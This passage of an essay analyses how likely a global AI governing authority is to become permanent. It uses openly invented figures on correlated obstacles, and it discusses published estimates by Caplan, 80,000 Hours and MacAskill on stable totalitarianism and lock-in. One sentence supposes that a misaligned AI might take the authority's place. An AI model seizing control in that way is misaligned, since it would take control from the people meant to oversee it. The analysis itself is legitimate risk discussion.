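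The obstacles to a lasting authority are not independent, because reliable AI would help with several of them. Suppose developers have a 50% chance of making AI reliable. If they succeed, the authority has a 90% chance of overcoming each of four other obstacles: factions, loss of support, monitoring costs and drift. If they fail, it has a 10% chance of overcoming each. Its overall chance for each obstacle is still 50%. The chance that AI is reliable and the authority overcomes all four is 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 33%, compared with 3% if the obstacles were independent.

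The remaining reasons are the authority's dependence on states and the spread of AI. These could also be linked, since an authority that owned the world's chip factories would be less vulnerable to both.

| How the obstacles are related | Chance of overcoming all seven |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.8% |
| Four depend on reliable AI, the other two are independent | 8% |
| Four depend on reliable AI, the other two stand or fall together | 16% |

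The numbers in the table are invented. Every row gives the authority a 50% chance of overcoming each obstacle. Two people could agree about each reason for doubt and still differ twentyfold in their estimates of how likely the authority is to become permanent.

Overcoming some obstacles makes others harder to overcome, which helps the skeptic. An authority could prevent drift by halting its own research, but rivals might then catch up. If it could solve either problem only by failing at the other, it would have no chance of solving both, even if it had a 50% chance of solving each one.

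Even if a global AI authority were unlikely to overcome all seven obstacles, people could still lose control, because a misaligned AI might take the authority's place.

### Published probabilities

In 2008 Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 years. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, also quotes his estimates for particular conditions.

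| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and people keep their reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two estimates differ by a factor of 250. If the two conditions behind them were the only possibilities, his overall 5% would imply about a 20% chance that the world ends up with a single country. He worried that exaggerated fears of doom could be used as an excuse for world government, and wrote that unification might be a greater threat than the dangers it was meant to prevent. A global AI authority would fall between the two conditions, because it could govern AI while nearly 200 countries kept their independence, at least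 formally.

Caplan's 5% also refers to totalitarianism that lasts a thousand years, not forever. An older version of the 80,000 Hours article described it as the risk of perpetual totalitarianism, which is a much stronger claim. Caplan admitted to "guesswork". He added on the blog Econlib in 2008 that anyone who feared for their own future after reading his chapter was taking him too seriously.

For about the next century, 80,000 Hours roughly estimated a 25% chance that technology would make it possible for a leader to entrench their rule, a 25% chance that somebody would try, and a 5% chance that they would succeed. The product is about 0.3%. Multiplying is valid if each number assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but the result is sensitive to small changes, and doubling all three numbers gives 2.5%. MacAskill would probably raise the second number, since he thinks attempts to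 hold on to power have been common throughout history. The third is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so it would be too low if people stopped worrying.

MacAskill's own estimate concerns the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. He expects it to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The expected fall would be a third if there were a one in three chance that events this century settled the outcome completely, and they otherwise left the odds unchanged. It would also be a third if events were certain to shift the odds to about 79 to 21 one way or the other, without settling the outcome.

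His one in three estimate covers space settlement, the design of new minds and many other changes, and he says he is not confident that they will happen, so it is not the probability of permanent rule. The figure of at least 20% from *AGI and Lock-in* concerns whether an extremely stable society is feasible, not whether anyone will build one.

Nobody can check these numbers in time to learn from them. Caplan's question could not be answered yes before 3008, and nobody has a track record of forecasting over such periods. The estimates come from a few people's judgement, and neither Caplan's figures nor those of 80,000 Hours are specifically about a global AI authority. Caplan's conditional estimates are more useful than his 5%, because they show that he thought the most important factor was whether independent countries would still exist.
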